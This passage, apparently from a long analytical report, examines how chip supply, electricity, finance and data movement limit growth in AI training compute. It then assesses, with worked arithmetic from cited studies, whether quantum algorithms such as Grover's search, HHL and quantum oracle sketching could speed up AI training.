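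Construction time makes the next few years somewhat easier to predict. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so one begun in November 2026 would open around the end of 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI lists, Meta's Hyperion, is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growing from 1.5 million to that size in 14 months would mean a doubling time of nearly 11 months, whereas the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The plans imply slower growth, unless a company expands another site faster than expected, as seems to have happened with Colossus 2. In June, Epoch AI expected that site to reach 1.1 million in July.

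### Factory output and memory

A single training site still needs only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that global capacity had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents, ten times the capacity of Colossus 2 today. Factory output therefore limits the industry more than it limits any single training run.

The 2024 scaling study estimated that AI chip production could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year until 2030. Pilz and colleagues calculated that production would then be between 7.4 million and 144 million chips a year, and that their projected leading machine, with 2 million chips, would use between 1 and 27 percent of them. These ranges are wide because future production was very uncertain.

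Sales since then fit the upper half of the estimate. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and the speed per chip grows between 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold, the number of chips must be growing between 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, similarly assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with chip production growing 1.65-fold and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. On those figures, better chips would account for about 37 percent of the growth.

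Some factories can still raise output quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so more chips provided over 70 percent of the increase and faster chips the rest. However, these figures cover only one supplier and one quarter, so they don't establish a trend.

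AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory. Their combined memory bandwidth had grown 4.1-fold a year to reach 70 million terabytes per second by March 2026, equal to that of 21 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Memory makers have evidently kept the AI industry supplied so far, but this has caused shortages for other buyers, which the TOP500's organisers complain about.

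Developers have to split this supply between training models and serving users, and the chips they set aside for training can't earn money from customers. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 on an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI had found in May that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

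### Finance

A training run costs much less than the hardware it uses. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips, servers and networks for training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million. They counted only the value that the hardware lost during the run, because a company can reuse the hardware. They assumed that the hardware's value falls by about 28 percent a year as newer chips make it obsolete, so a three-month run uses up about 8 percent of the chips' value.

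They expected the most expensive run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A developer can spread the cost by renting chips, but somebody still has to pay for the hardware up front, mostly a few very large companies. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep building.

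AI developers' spending is growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes.

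Cost seems the limit most likely to slow growth within a few years. Electricity and chip production can keep growing at roughly their present rates for a while, but spending that quadruples every year soon exceeds any company's revenue unless the revenue quadruples too. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment produces better AI, better AI attracts users, and users attract more investment. The cycle has worked so far, but it will stop if customers stop paying more for better models, even if power and chips are plentiful.

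### Data movement in the largest runs

Chips in a large training run have to wait for one another, and more money can't fully solve that problem. The 2024 paper *Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimated that, in three-month runs, communication between chips would start to waste a significant share of the hardware above about 10^28 FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as much, less than two years after Grok 4's.

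Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its training run was still the largest known a year later. On the earlier trend, the largest run would have been about five times that size by then. This could be an early sign of slowing, but companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so larger ones may have gone unreported.

Developers can also raise the 10^28 limit with larger batches, if those work, or with faster network connections. The example with 16,384 chips assumed connections of 50 gigabytes per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, combining the results would take about 0.014 seconds, and a million chips would spend far less of each step waiting.

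Splitting a training run between sites would ease the power shortage at any one site, and Pilz and colleagues expect more companies to try it. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. The data split suits long distances best, because complete copies of the model need to exchange results only once per step, while chips that share a matrix have to do so in every layer. The Colossus 1 case shows that distance and mismatched chips can still make such an attempt fail.

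### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. It measures progress by the "time horizon" used by METR, which evaluates AI systems. This is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

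In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. A slowdown therefore does its damage twice, by shrinking the training runs and by slowing the research that makes each run more efficient. If developers divide their computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions, and past trends continue to hold, the model gives a simple rule:

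future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the exponential rate, so a fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year is a 43 percent drop. A drop that large would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 12 months.

To forecast progress, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, in which growth continues at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI agents would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years, because that milestone is harder to reach and more of the time needed to reach it falls in the period of slow growth.

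Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. If their model is right, a tenfold increase in compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same factor in every family and at every size. A single rate of improvement explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each language model had used its compute. But the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest language models. They inferred many of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and they do not consider the result decisive.

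The forecast depends most on the assumption that computing power, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI systems do the research themselves and improve software quickly without more chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model, so that growth in the time horizon depends on a weighted sum of growth in computing power and growth in research labor. If AI systems count as labor and their numbers rise fast, slower growth in computing would delay progress by less. But AI systems also need chips to run on, so the slowdown would still affect the research labor they provide. Since the forecast came out, METR has reported faster growth in the time horizon, which makes the forecast's calendar dates less reliable than its estimate of how strongly progress depends on computing power.

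## The case that quantum computers will bring the next step

If chips, electricity and money all become harder to add, AI will need another source of computing power. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, argue that quantum computers will provide it. Like Sutton, they credit hardware with most of AI's progress, and they think GPUs are running into limits of cost and energy. They put AI's present age at about 75 and predict that it will have "morphed into Quantum AI" by the time it turns one hundred, around 2050. Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing lab, Google Quantum AI, and Spiropulu, a Caltech physicist, co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have an interest in the prediction.

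### Three versions of the claim

Some of these statements are about training AI models faster. When Google announced its Willow chip in December 2024, Neven wrote in *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* that quantum computing will be indispensable for "training and optimizing certain learning architectures". Google also promises "new ways for AI models to train" in the program for *Building the quantum-AI future with Hartmut Neven and Jeff Dean*, a talk at its 2026 developer conference.

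Spiropulu and Neven give the example of a 2021 quantum algorithm for training neural networks, which Neven helped to write. They assume that a network has about as many weights as training examples, n, and that training passes over the examples t times. Ordinary training then takes about t × n² steps, while the quantum algorithm takes about n + t × log n. With a trillion examples and one pass, ordinary training takes about 10^24 steps and the quantum algorithm about 10^12. But the algorithm works only for certain wide and deep networks, and it needs quantum random access memory (QRAM), a device for loading ordinary data into a quantum computer quickly. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "aspirational".

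Other researchers claim that quantum computers will learn things that ordinary computers can't. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, a Caltech researcher looks forward to "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering classical AI" ("classical" means non-quantum). Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, is more modest. He asks whether quantum circuits can represent useful functions that ordinary models of similar size can't, rather than whether they can replace neural networks.

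Neven also claims in his Willow announcement that quantum computers will collect "training data that's inaccessible to classical machines". An AI that learns from such data could still run on GPUs.

### How a quantum computer works

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives a 0 or a 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. A qubit with two nonzero amplitudes is in a superposition. Measurement ends the superposition, so nobody can read the amplitudes directly.

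Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One common operation, the Hadamard gate, changes the amplitudes (a, b) into

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

A qubit that is certainly 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). The gate changes them to (0.71, 0.71), so measuring the qubit now would be like tossing a fair coin. If the gate acts again before any measurement, the amplitudes return to (1, 0) and the result is certainly 0, whereas a second toss would not make a coin predictable. The two contributions to the amplitude for 1 are +0.5 and −0.5, and they cancel, an effect physicists call interference.

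If another operation changes the sign of the second amplitude between the two gates, the amplitudes become (0.71, −0.71). Their squares are the same as before, so a measurement at that point could not detect the change. After the second gate, the amplitudes are (0, 1), and a measurement is certain to give 1. Quantum algorithms do this on a larger scale, marking information in the signs of amplitudes and then using interference to make it detectable by measurement.

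A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every possible string of n bits. Sixty qubits have about 10^18, and an operation on one qubit can change all of them. Measuring the 60 qubits yields only 60 bits. If a program checks every possible answer in superposition and then measures, it gets one of them at random, which is no better than guessing. People often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once because one operation can change all the amplitudes, but this description leaves out the effect of measurement.

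To outperform a classical computer, a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this only for problems with a suitable structure. Spiropulu and Neven count at least 70 quantum algorithms with an advantage over classical ones. Their best example is factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. No such algorithm is known for most everyday software. A quantum computer could run that software in about the same number of steps, but each step would take much longer.

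### Grover's search

Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm finds one marked item among N when the only way to tell whether an item is the right one is to check it. It needs about 0.8 × √N steps, while an ordinary computer has to check half the items on average.

With four items, two qubits are enough, and each item starts with an amplitude of 0.5. The checking program changes the sign of the right item's amplitude, giving (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has an average of 0.25. The next operation reflects every amplitude about that average, replacing a with 2 × 0.25 − a. The three wrong items go to 0 and the right one goes to 1, so a measurement is certain to find it after a single check.

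With a million items, the right item starts with a probability of one in a million, but its amplitude is the square root of that, 0.001. The speedup comes from building up the amplitude. Each round adds about 0.002 to it at first, and after about 785 rounds it is close to 1. The algorithm has to stop then, because further rounds would make the amplitude fall again.

This quadratic speedup is real, but it does little for neural networks. A tiny network with 100 weights of 8 bits each has 2^800 possible settings. Searching them with Grover's algorithm would still take about 2^400 steps, or about 10^120, which is far too many to run. Ordinary training uses backpropagation instead of a blind search and could train such a network in thousands of steps. Spiropulu and Neven list Grover's algorithm for data search and for finding rare events, and note that the speedup shows only in long computations.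 For optimization, which includes training, they say researchers have established larger speedups only for very specific problems.

### The Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd algorithm

The 2009 algorithm of Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd offers an exponential speedup in solving sets of linear equations, written Ax = b. Here A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list, and x is the list to be found. Fitting a straight line to data is one such problem.

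The method depends on special directions, called eigenvectors, along which A only stretches or shrinks things. Suppose A multiplies by 4 along one direction and by 0.5 along another. If b is one unit along each, x must be 0.25 units along one and 2 along the other. Solving the equations therefore means dividing each part of b by its own stretching factor. The quantum computer does it like this:

1. It stores b in the amplitudes of a group of qubits. Thirty qubits have room for a billion entries.
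2. It lets the qubits evolve in a way that depends on A, so that each part of b acquires a phase (a generalization of the plus or minus sign) at a rate set by its stretching factor. Interference converts these rates into numbers in some extra qubits.
3. It scales the amplitude of each part in proportion to 1 divided by its factor. This sometimes fails, and the computer then has to start again.
4. It reverses step 2 to clear the extra qubits. The remaining amplitudes are proportional to x.

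The number of steps grows with the logarithm of N, the number of unknowns, while an ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write x down. But to achieve this speedup, the computer must be able to load b quickly and look up entries of A in superposition. Most entries of A must be zero, or A must have some other convenient structure. The largest and smallest stretching factors must not be too far apart, or the number of steps rises sharply. And the user must want only a summary of x, such as a weighted total, because reading a billion amplitudes would take more than a billion runs.

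Ordinary computers can also do better than the exponential comparison implies. Kerenidis describes work by Ewin Tang and others, who gave ordinary algorithms a comparable shortcut for sampling from the data. This cut the quantum speedup from exponential to polynomial for a broad class of linear problems. He adds that these new algorithms seem slower in practice than the standard ones, so a useful quantum advantage may remain.

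A neural network can't be written as a set of linear equations, because it applies nonlinear functions, such as AlexNet's max(0, x), between its layers. The 2021 training algorithm avoids this problem by working with very wide networks, whose training is approximately linear.

### The memory theorem of April 2026

The strongest recent result deals with memory and avoids QRAM. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, proved that a small quantum computer can do certain machine-learning tasks for which any ordinary computer needs exponentially more memory. (The lead author, Haimeng Zhao, who also wrote the Quantum Frontiers post, is not the Zhao of the DeepSeek paper. Neven is a co-author.)

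One of the tasks is to sort items into two classes, such as positive and negative movie reviews. Each review is a list of D features, for example which words it contains. The program gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features in a review, and takes the sign of the total as its answer. It chooses the list of weights, w, to minimize

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X is the table of reviews, y lists the correct answers as +1 or −1, and λ discourages large weights. The best weights are the solution to a set of linear equations, so quantum methods for linear equations apply if the computer can look up the reviews in superposition.

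The team's method for doing that, quantum oracle sketching, uses each example once and then discards it. In the simplest case, the computer has to flip the sign of the amplitude for every item x where a yes-or-no function f(x) is 1. Examples arrive at random. Whenever one with f(x) = 1 arrives, the computer turns the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle:

angle = 180° × number of items / number of examples

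With 1,000 items and 100,000 examples, each turn is 1.8 degrees. Every item appears about 100 times, so its turns add up to about 180 degrees, which changes the sign. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows. A program that looks up the data Q times needs a fresh batch of examples for every lookup, and each lookup must be Q times more accurate, so the total number of examples grows with Q².

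This works if the examples are drawn independently. If the same examples keep recurring close together, the computer needs proportionally more examples, as *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) also notes.

For N reviews with D features each, the quantum computer needs roughly N examples, and the number of qubits it needs grows only as a power of log D. An ordinary computer can't do the task if its memory grows more slowly than about D^0.99. Doubling the number of features would therefore require almost twice as much memory on an ordinary computer but only slightly more qubits. The team proved similar results for linear equations and for principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most.

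To prove the limit on ordinary computers, Zhao and colleagues constructed data in which every useful piece of information is spread over separate blocks of examples. A computer with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. If it sees M examples in blocks of N, it crosses about M/N boundaries, so it can gather at most about S × M/N bits. The less memory it has, the more examples it needs. This argument doesn't depend on the computer's speed, so unlimited time would not help. If the data also keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a computer with too little memory needs vastly more examples than the quantum computer.

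The quantum method works on any data in which most features of each item are zero, the equations are well behaved, and the item to classify is not too close to the boundary between the classes. The limit on ordinary computers is a worst-case result, and nobody has proved that real movie reviews are as hard as the constructed data.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method numerically on real data: movie reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. They found that fewer than 60 logical qubits (qubits protected from errors) could match ordinary methods that stored ten thousand to a million times as many numbers. They calculated this on ordinary computers, without running the method on quantum hardware or simulating the full circuits.

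The saving is also less impressive in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes in 32-bit format, and one H100 has more than 300 times that much memory. If an ordinary computer has enough memory for the data, its running time grows at about the same rate as the quantum computer's, and the team says the ordinary computer may be faster in practice. According to a post on Quantum Frontiers, 300 logical qubits would beat a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, but this would also take a universe-sized dataset and a matching amount of time.

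The method would be most useful where data arrive too fast to store. The post's example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that produces petabytes of data an hour and may keep only one event in 100,000. AI companies, by contrast, can easily store their text. Ten trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Their memory problem is mostly bandwidth, which the theorem does not address. According to the post, the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

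In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) makes a first attempt to adapt the method to existing machines. He points out that the method also requires the qubits to keep their state while the whole stream of examples arrives, and the computer to accept new data in the middle of a run. He therefore prepared the operations in advance on an ordinary computer and tested them on matching related DNA sequences. Relatively few examples were enough, but the resulting programs were still too long for current quantum computers, and preparing them in advance gives up the guaranteed saving in memory.

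### Generating what ordinary computers cannot

Quantum computers already beat ordinary ones at producing random strings of bits from certain complicated probability distributions. Google says its Willow chip took under five minutes on a case that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10^25 years. Google also says the benchmark has no known practical use. The chip only ran a circuit that people had given it, without learning from data.

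Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) added learning from data in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*. They designed quantum circuits that turn one string of bits into another at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable settings. The more zeros the input has, the harder it is for an ordinary computer to imitate the output. But the training data also include easier inputs, from which an ordinary computer can work out the settings efficiently. Even with the settings known, producing new outputs takes a quantum computer. Unlike the memory theorem, the proof that ordinary computers can't do this efficiently relies on widely believed but unproven conjectures.

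The Google team chose a circuit's settings in advance, generated training data from an ideal version of the circuit, and recovered the settings to within 0.001 on an ordinary computer. They then ran the trained circuit on up to 68 qubits. They gave the same data to a transformer and a decision-tree program. Both did well on small cases, but on larger ones the quantum computer's outputs matched the correct distribution much better than theirs.

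The 68-qubit run, 12 steps deep, is equivalent to an 816-qubit circuit with very few steps. Huang and colleagues say that ordinary computers can probably still simulate this and that a better simulation program might reproduce some of the results. They estimate that the advantage begins at the equivalent of 34,304 qubits. Their evidence at that size comes from translating an earlier 67-qubit Google experiment into the new form. They calculate that a million samples would be enough to learn its settings, and that the Frontier supercomputer would do worse even if it ran for 18,000 years. Nobody has yet done both the learning and the generation in one experiment of that size.

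The task also favored the quantum computer, because the data came from a quantum circuit of the same design as the one that learned from them. A transformer that fails to imitate a quantum circuit may still be the better model for text or images. The team says one remaining step is to find practical data that suit quantum models. The experiment provides no evidence that quantum computers can speed up training, since an ordinary computer did the training.

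Large quantum circuits are also hard to train. In many designs, the effect of each setting on the error shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, leaving too little signal to guide training. Researchers call this a barren plateau. Huang and colleagues avoid it by learning the circuit in small pieces. But Kerenidis points out that circuits simple enough to avoid barren plateaus are often simple enough for ordinary computers to simulate.

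The other reason is the amount of computation each training step takes. Backpropagation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running a neural network once, however many weights the network has. The standard method for quantum circuits needs two different circuit runs for every setting, each repeated many times because measurements are random. Kerenidis proposes a circuit that he says is trainable, is hard to simulate and takes less computation to train. With 1,000 qubits and his "particle number" (a measure of how hard the circuit is to simulate) set to 100, it would need 400,000 different runs per training step instead of 4 million. He says that only tests on real data and hardware can show whether such circuits are useful.

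### Quantum computers as a source of data

Using quantum computers to produce data avoids most of these problems. The computer needs only a short description of a molecule as input and returns a few measured quantities. Molecules also follow quantum mechanics, and the time ordinary computers need to solve its equations generally grows exponentially with the size of the system. Spiropulu and Neven compare the quantum computer to a programmable laboratory for experiments that would otherwise be difficult or impossible.

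Spiropulu and Neven think quantum computers could help AI predict the structure of proteins. Existing models learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of known structures that took 50 years to assemble, and lack good data on cases such as proteins bound to a membrane. Quantum computers could help work out more structures from magnetic resonance measurements. Another example is the extremely hot, dense matter inside a fusion experiment, which lasts for a tiny fraction of a second. They say a full second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

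The evidence is still at an early stage. In October 2025, Chen and Devoret announced in *Our quantum hardware* the "first-ever demonstration of verifiable quantum advantage", on Willow. According to Spiropulu and Neven, Willow outperformed classical supercomputers at calculating how information spreads through a quantum system, which is useful for interpreting magnetic resonance data. They call it the first such result relevant to AI. In related work, Google and researchers at Berkeley recovered details of the shape of organic molecules much smaller than proteins.

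If the method scales up, AI models for chemistry and biology could improve quickly, because good data are scarce in those fields. Language models would gain much less, since they learn mainly from text. In both cases, companies would still need GPUs to train the models.

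## Whether a quantum computer could speed up AI training

A quantum algorithm can need far fewer steps than an ordinary one and still take longer, because each step on a quantum computer is slow. No known quantum algorithm for AI training saves nearly enough steps to make up for this. Researchers disagree about how far improvements in algorithms and machines could change that.

### When fewer steps save time and money

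In 2023, Choi and colleagues published a framework for deciding when a quantum computer is worth using, which they call quantum economic advantage. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, apply it to the neural networks behind modern AI. A problem has to meet two conditions:

- It is large enough that the saved steps outweigh the higher cost of each step.
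- It is small enough for a quantum computer to finish. Gundlach and colleagues allow a month for one part of the training process and about a year for a complete training run.

They estimate that a dollar buys about 10^13 times as many operations on an ordinary computer as on a quantum computer. Three factors multiply to give this handicap:

- A basic quantum operation, called a gate, takes about 1,000 times as long as a GPU operation.
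- Correcting errors slows the quantum computer by another factor of about 100.
- For the same money, GPUs do about 100 million times as many operations in parallel.

A 27-qubit IBM processor costs $1.60 a second in the cloud, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a dollar would buy about 10^5 error-corrected operations. An H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10^18 operations. Both figures are rough. The H100 figure assumes sparsity, which doubles the chip's speed. But a 27-qubit processor is far too small for strong error correction, so error-corrected operations will probably cost more than estimated at first.

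Suppose an ordinary algorithm needs x steps and a quantum algorithm needs only √x, as in Grover's search. They cost the same when

10^13 × √x = x, which gives x = 10^26

At that size, either computer would cost about $100 million. The ordinary computer could split the work across 100,000 H100s and, at peak speed, finish in less than two weeks. The quantum computer would need 10^13 steps, which would take about three years at 100,000 steps a second. In a month, it could handle a problem of size 7 × 10^22 at most, at a cost of about $2.6 million, compared with $70,000 on an ordinary computer. With today's handicap, no problem of this kind meets both conditions.

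### Four parts of the training process

The table applies the same arithmetic to other algorithms, using the formulas from Gundlach and colleagues without constant factors. A quantum computer breaks even when it needs 10^13 times fewer steps than a classical one.

| Task | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Saving at a realistic size | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two N-by-N matrices | N³ | N² | 16,000-fold for 16,384 rows | 10^13 rows |
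| Searching N training settings | N | √N | 20-fold for 400 settings | 10^26 settings |
| Attention over N tokens | N² | N^1.5 | 1,000-fold for a million tokens | 10^26 tokens |
| Clustering N items | N | log N | 230-billion-fold for 10^13 items | 5 × 10^14 items |

Matrix multiplication matters most because it makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training. A quantum computer needs at least about N² steps to multiply two N-by-N matrices, since the result has N² entries to write down. Gundlach and colleagues also varied their assumptions about future hardware, and the date at which quantum matrix multiplication would become worthwhile was almost always later than 2050. Faster gates helped more than adding qubits faster, which made little difference because the calculations reach their time limit before they use all the available qubits.

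Developers also search for good hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Allowing for improvements in hardware, Gundlach and colleagues forecast a threshold of 10^24 experiments for a quantum search. The largest search they know of had several hundred. Grover's method also fails easily if the same settings give different results from one run to the next, as they often do when training starts from random weights.

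Attention is the part of a transformer that compares every token in a text with every other. The quantum version works only if each token has strong links to just a few others, and even then it saves far too little, as the table shows.

Clustering groups similar items, and AI developers use it to remove duplicates from training data and choose useful examples. It is the only task in the table where the saving comes within a factor of 100 of the handicap. Language-model datasets have about 10^13 tokens and have been more than doubling every year. If that growth continued, they could reach the break-even size within about six years. However, the quantum method works only on data that fall into clear groups, and it needs a fast way to load the data. It would also speed up only data preparation, and GPUs would still do the training.

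### Loading data and reading results

If a quantum computer reads N items one by one, loading takes N steps, so an algorithm that then needs only log N steps saves no time overall. Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would instead let the computer look up many items in superposition. The best-known design, bucket-brigade QRAM, stores the data at the ends of a branching tree of switches. To look up one of a trillion items, a signal passes through about 40 switches.

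But the tree needs about a trillion switches. Correcting errors would mean working on all of them rather than just the 40 in use, which would cancel the saving. Without error correction, an algorithm that makes many lookups needs very reliable switches. The Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd (HHL) algorithm for linear equations makes few lookups and can tolerate realistic error rates. Grover's search of a trillion items makes about a million lookups, so each switch would have to fail less than once in a million uses. Current quantum gates fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 uses.

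Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Jaques and Rattew, which suggests that QRAM might limit some algorithms to about a trillion (2^40) items. Clustering would need about 500 times that many items to break even. The method Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026 avoids QRAM, but it has to read every example, so it saves memory rather than time.

Reading the full answer from HHL also takes many runs. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, note that reading d weights with an error of ε takes at least about d/ε² runs. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights, so reading them with an error of 1 percent would take about 7 × 10^15 runs.

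The 2021 training algorithm that Spiropulu and Neven cite avoids this problem because it outputs only the answers a trained network would give, not the network's weights. For that reason, Gundlach and colleagues say it isn't strictly a training method. Its inventors showed that the MNIST handwritten digits meet the conditions the algorithm requires, but Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether other data would.

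### Speedups that ordinary computers matched

In 2019, Ewin Tang published a product-recommendation algorithm for ordinary computers that removed one of the best-known exponential speedups in quantum machine learning. The quantum method starts from a huge table of customers and products. It assumes that the table is low-rank, meaning that a few underlying tastes explain most of the entries, and that the table is stored in a way that makes it easy to load into qubits.

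Tang realized that the same storage lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, favoring large ones. A fairly small sample is enough to find a good recommendation, so the number of steps grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, as in the quantum method.

Other researchers extended the idea to linear equations, so HHL keeps its exponential advantage only if the table of coefficients is not low-rank. The replacement algorithms for ordinary computers are often slow in practice, and Gundlach and colleagues leave them out of most of their forecasts. Still, Tang's result shows that a speedup can depend on an unfair comparison, in this case one where only the quantum algorithm had its data stored in a convenient form.

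### Quantum networks and the difficulty of training them

Researchers can also train an adjustable quantum circuit instead of a neural network. Barren plateaus, where changing the circuit's settings barely changes the error, can make this impractical. If each added qubit halves a setting's effect on the error, the effect falls to about 10^-15 with 50 qubits. Measurement noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting such a small effect would take about 10^30 runs.

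The physicists Eisert and Preskill (2025), in *Mind the gaps*, share Kerenidis's concern that trainable circuits are often easy to simulate. They add that training can get stuck at settings that are better than any nearby ones but still poor. One possible remedy is a "warm start", in which an ordinary computer finds good initial settings, but nobody has yet shown that this gives a useful advantage.

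Gundlach and colleagues cite 2024 tests by Bowles and colleagues that found little or no advantage for many quantum networks. Those tests had to be small because ordinary computers can't simulate large quantum networks. They are only weak evidence about how large quantum networks would perform, since neural networks also looked disappointing until researchers could train large ones.

### The cost of a complete training method

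Liu and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for speeding up ordinary neural network training in 2024. It turns the whole series of weight adjustments into one set of linear equations:

1. Write each adjustment as a sum of terms that contain single weights, products of two weights, products of three, and so on.
2. Treat every product as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear.
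3. Drop the products of more than a few weights.
4. Combine the equations for all training steps and solve them with a relative of HHL.
5. Read out the largest weights.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, u, and each training step changes it to 0.9u + 0.01u². If v stands for u², the new u is 0.9u + 0.01v. The new v is 0.81v plus small terms in u³ and u⁴. Dropping those terms leaves two linear equations.

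The number of unknowns grows rapidly with the number of weights. A million weights, products of up to three weights, and 100 training steps give about 10^20 unknowns. An ordinary computer couldn't store that many, but about 70 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent them. The number of quantum steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

The method works only if most weights are zero and the errors from dropping terms fade. The second condition generally requires the training error to curve upward in every direction, like the inside of a bowl. In typical networks, it is flat or curves downward in many directions, and Wolf and colleagues call the requirement highly restrictive.

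Wolf and colleagues calculated when the method would be faster than an ordinary computer, starting with the equations alone and then adding the other costs. These results assume that 100 weights are not zero:

| What the calculation includes | Weights at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 10^3 | 10^9 seconds, or 32 years |
| Loading data and reading results as well | 10^6 | 10^19 seconds, or 320 billion years |
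| The whole process, compared with ordinary training | more than 10^20 | more than 10^19 seconds |

Reading the results raises the time from 10^9 to 10^19 seconds. The paper's readout method takes about r³/ε² runs for r weights at error ε, which is ten billion runs for 100 weights at 1 percent error.

The last row matters most, because nobody trains a network by solving these equations on an ordinary computer. The break-even time of 320 billion years is more than 20 times the age of the universe. A network with 10^20 weights would be about 150 million times the size of DeepSeek-V3.

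Making the network larger wouldn't increase the speedup much. Before the quantum computer can start, an ordinary computer has to calculate once how the error depends on each weight. Ordinary training repeats that calculation at every step, so over 100 steps the quantum method can be at most about 100 times faster. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, which is more realistic than only 100 nonzero weights, the quantum method is slower at any network size.

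#### Assumptions behind the estimate

Most of the assumptions favor the quantum computer, so the real break-even point may be even further away:

- Each T gate, the most expensive kind of error-corrected operation, takes 10 nanoseconds. A single round of error correction on Google's Willow chip takes about 100 times as long.
- The special quantum states that T gates use up are free and always ready.
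- The ordinary computer does 10^9 FLOP/s, about a millionth of an H100's speed.
- Runs that end in an unusable measurement cost nothing.
- The quantum computer returns only 100 weights, while ordinary training returns all of them.

Wolf and colleagues' estimate puts the quantum computer at a disadvantage because it assumes an older equation solver. They used that solver because nobody has published a full resource estimate for the better one that Liu and colleagues chose. Ignoring constant factors, the better solver would need about 400,000 times fewer steps, which would cut the break-even time to roughly 700,000 years and the break-even model size to about 2 × 10^14 weights. But replacing the slow ordinary processor in the comparison with a single H100 would raise the break-even size by a factor of about a million, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

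Wolf and colleagues point out that parallel machines could shorten the times drastically. At 10^9 FLOP/s, 10^19 seconds of work is 10^28 operations, which Colossus 2 could do in under three months at peak speed if it could store the weights. The quantum runs are independent, so many quantum computers could share them too, but even ten billion of them would need decades at the assumed speed.

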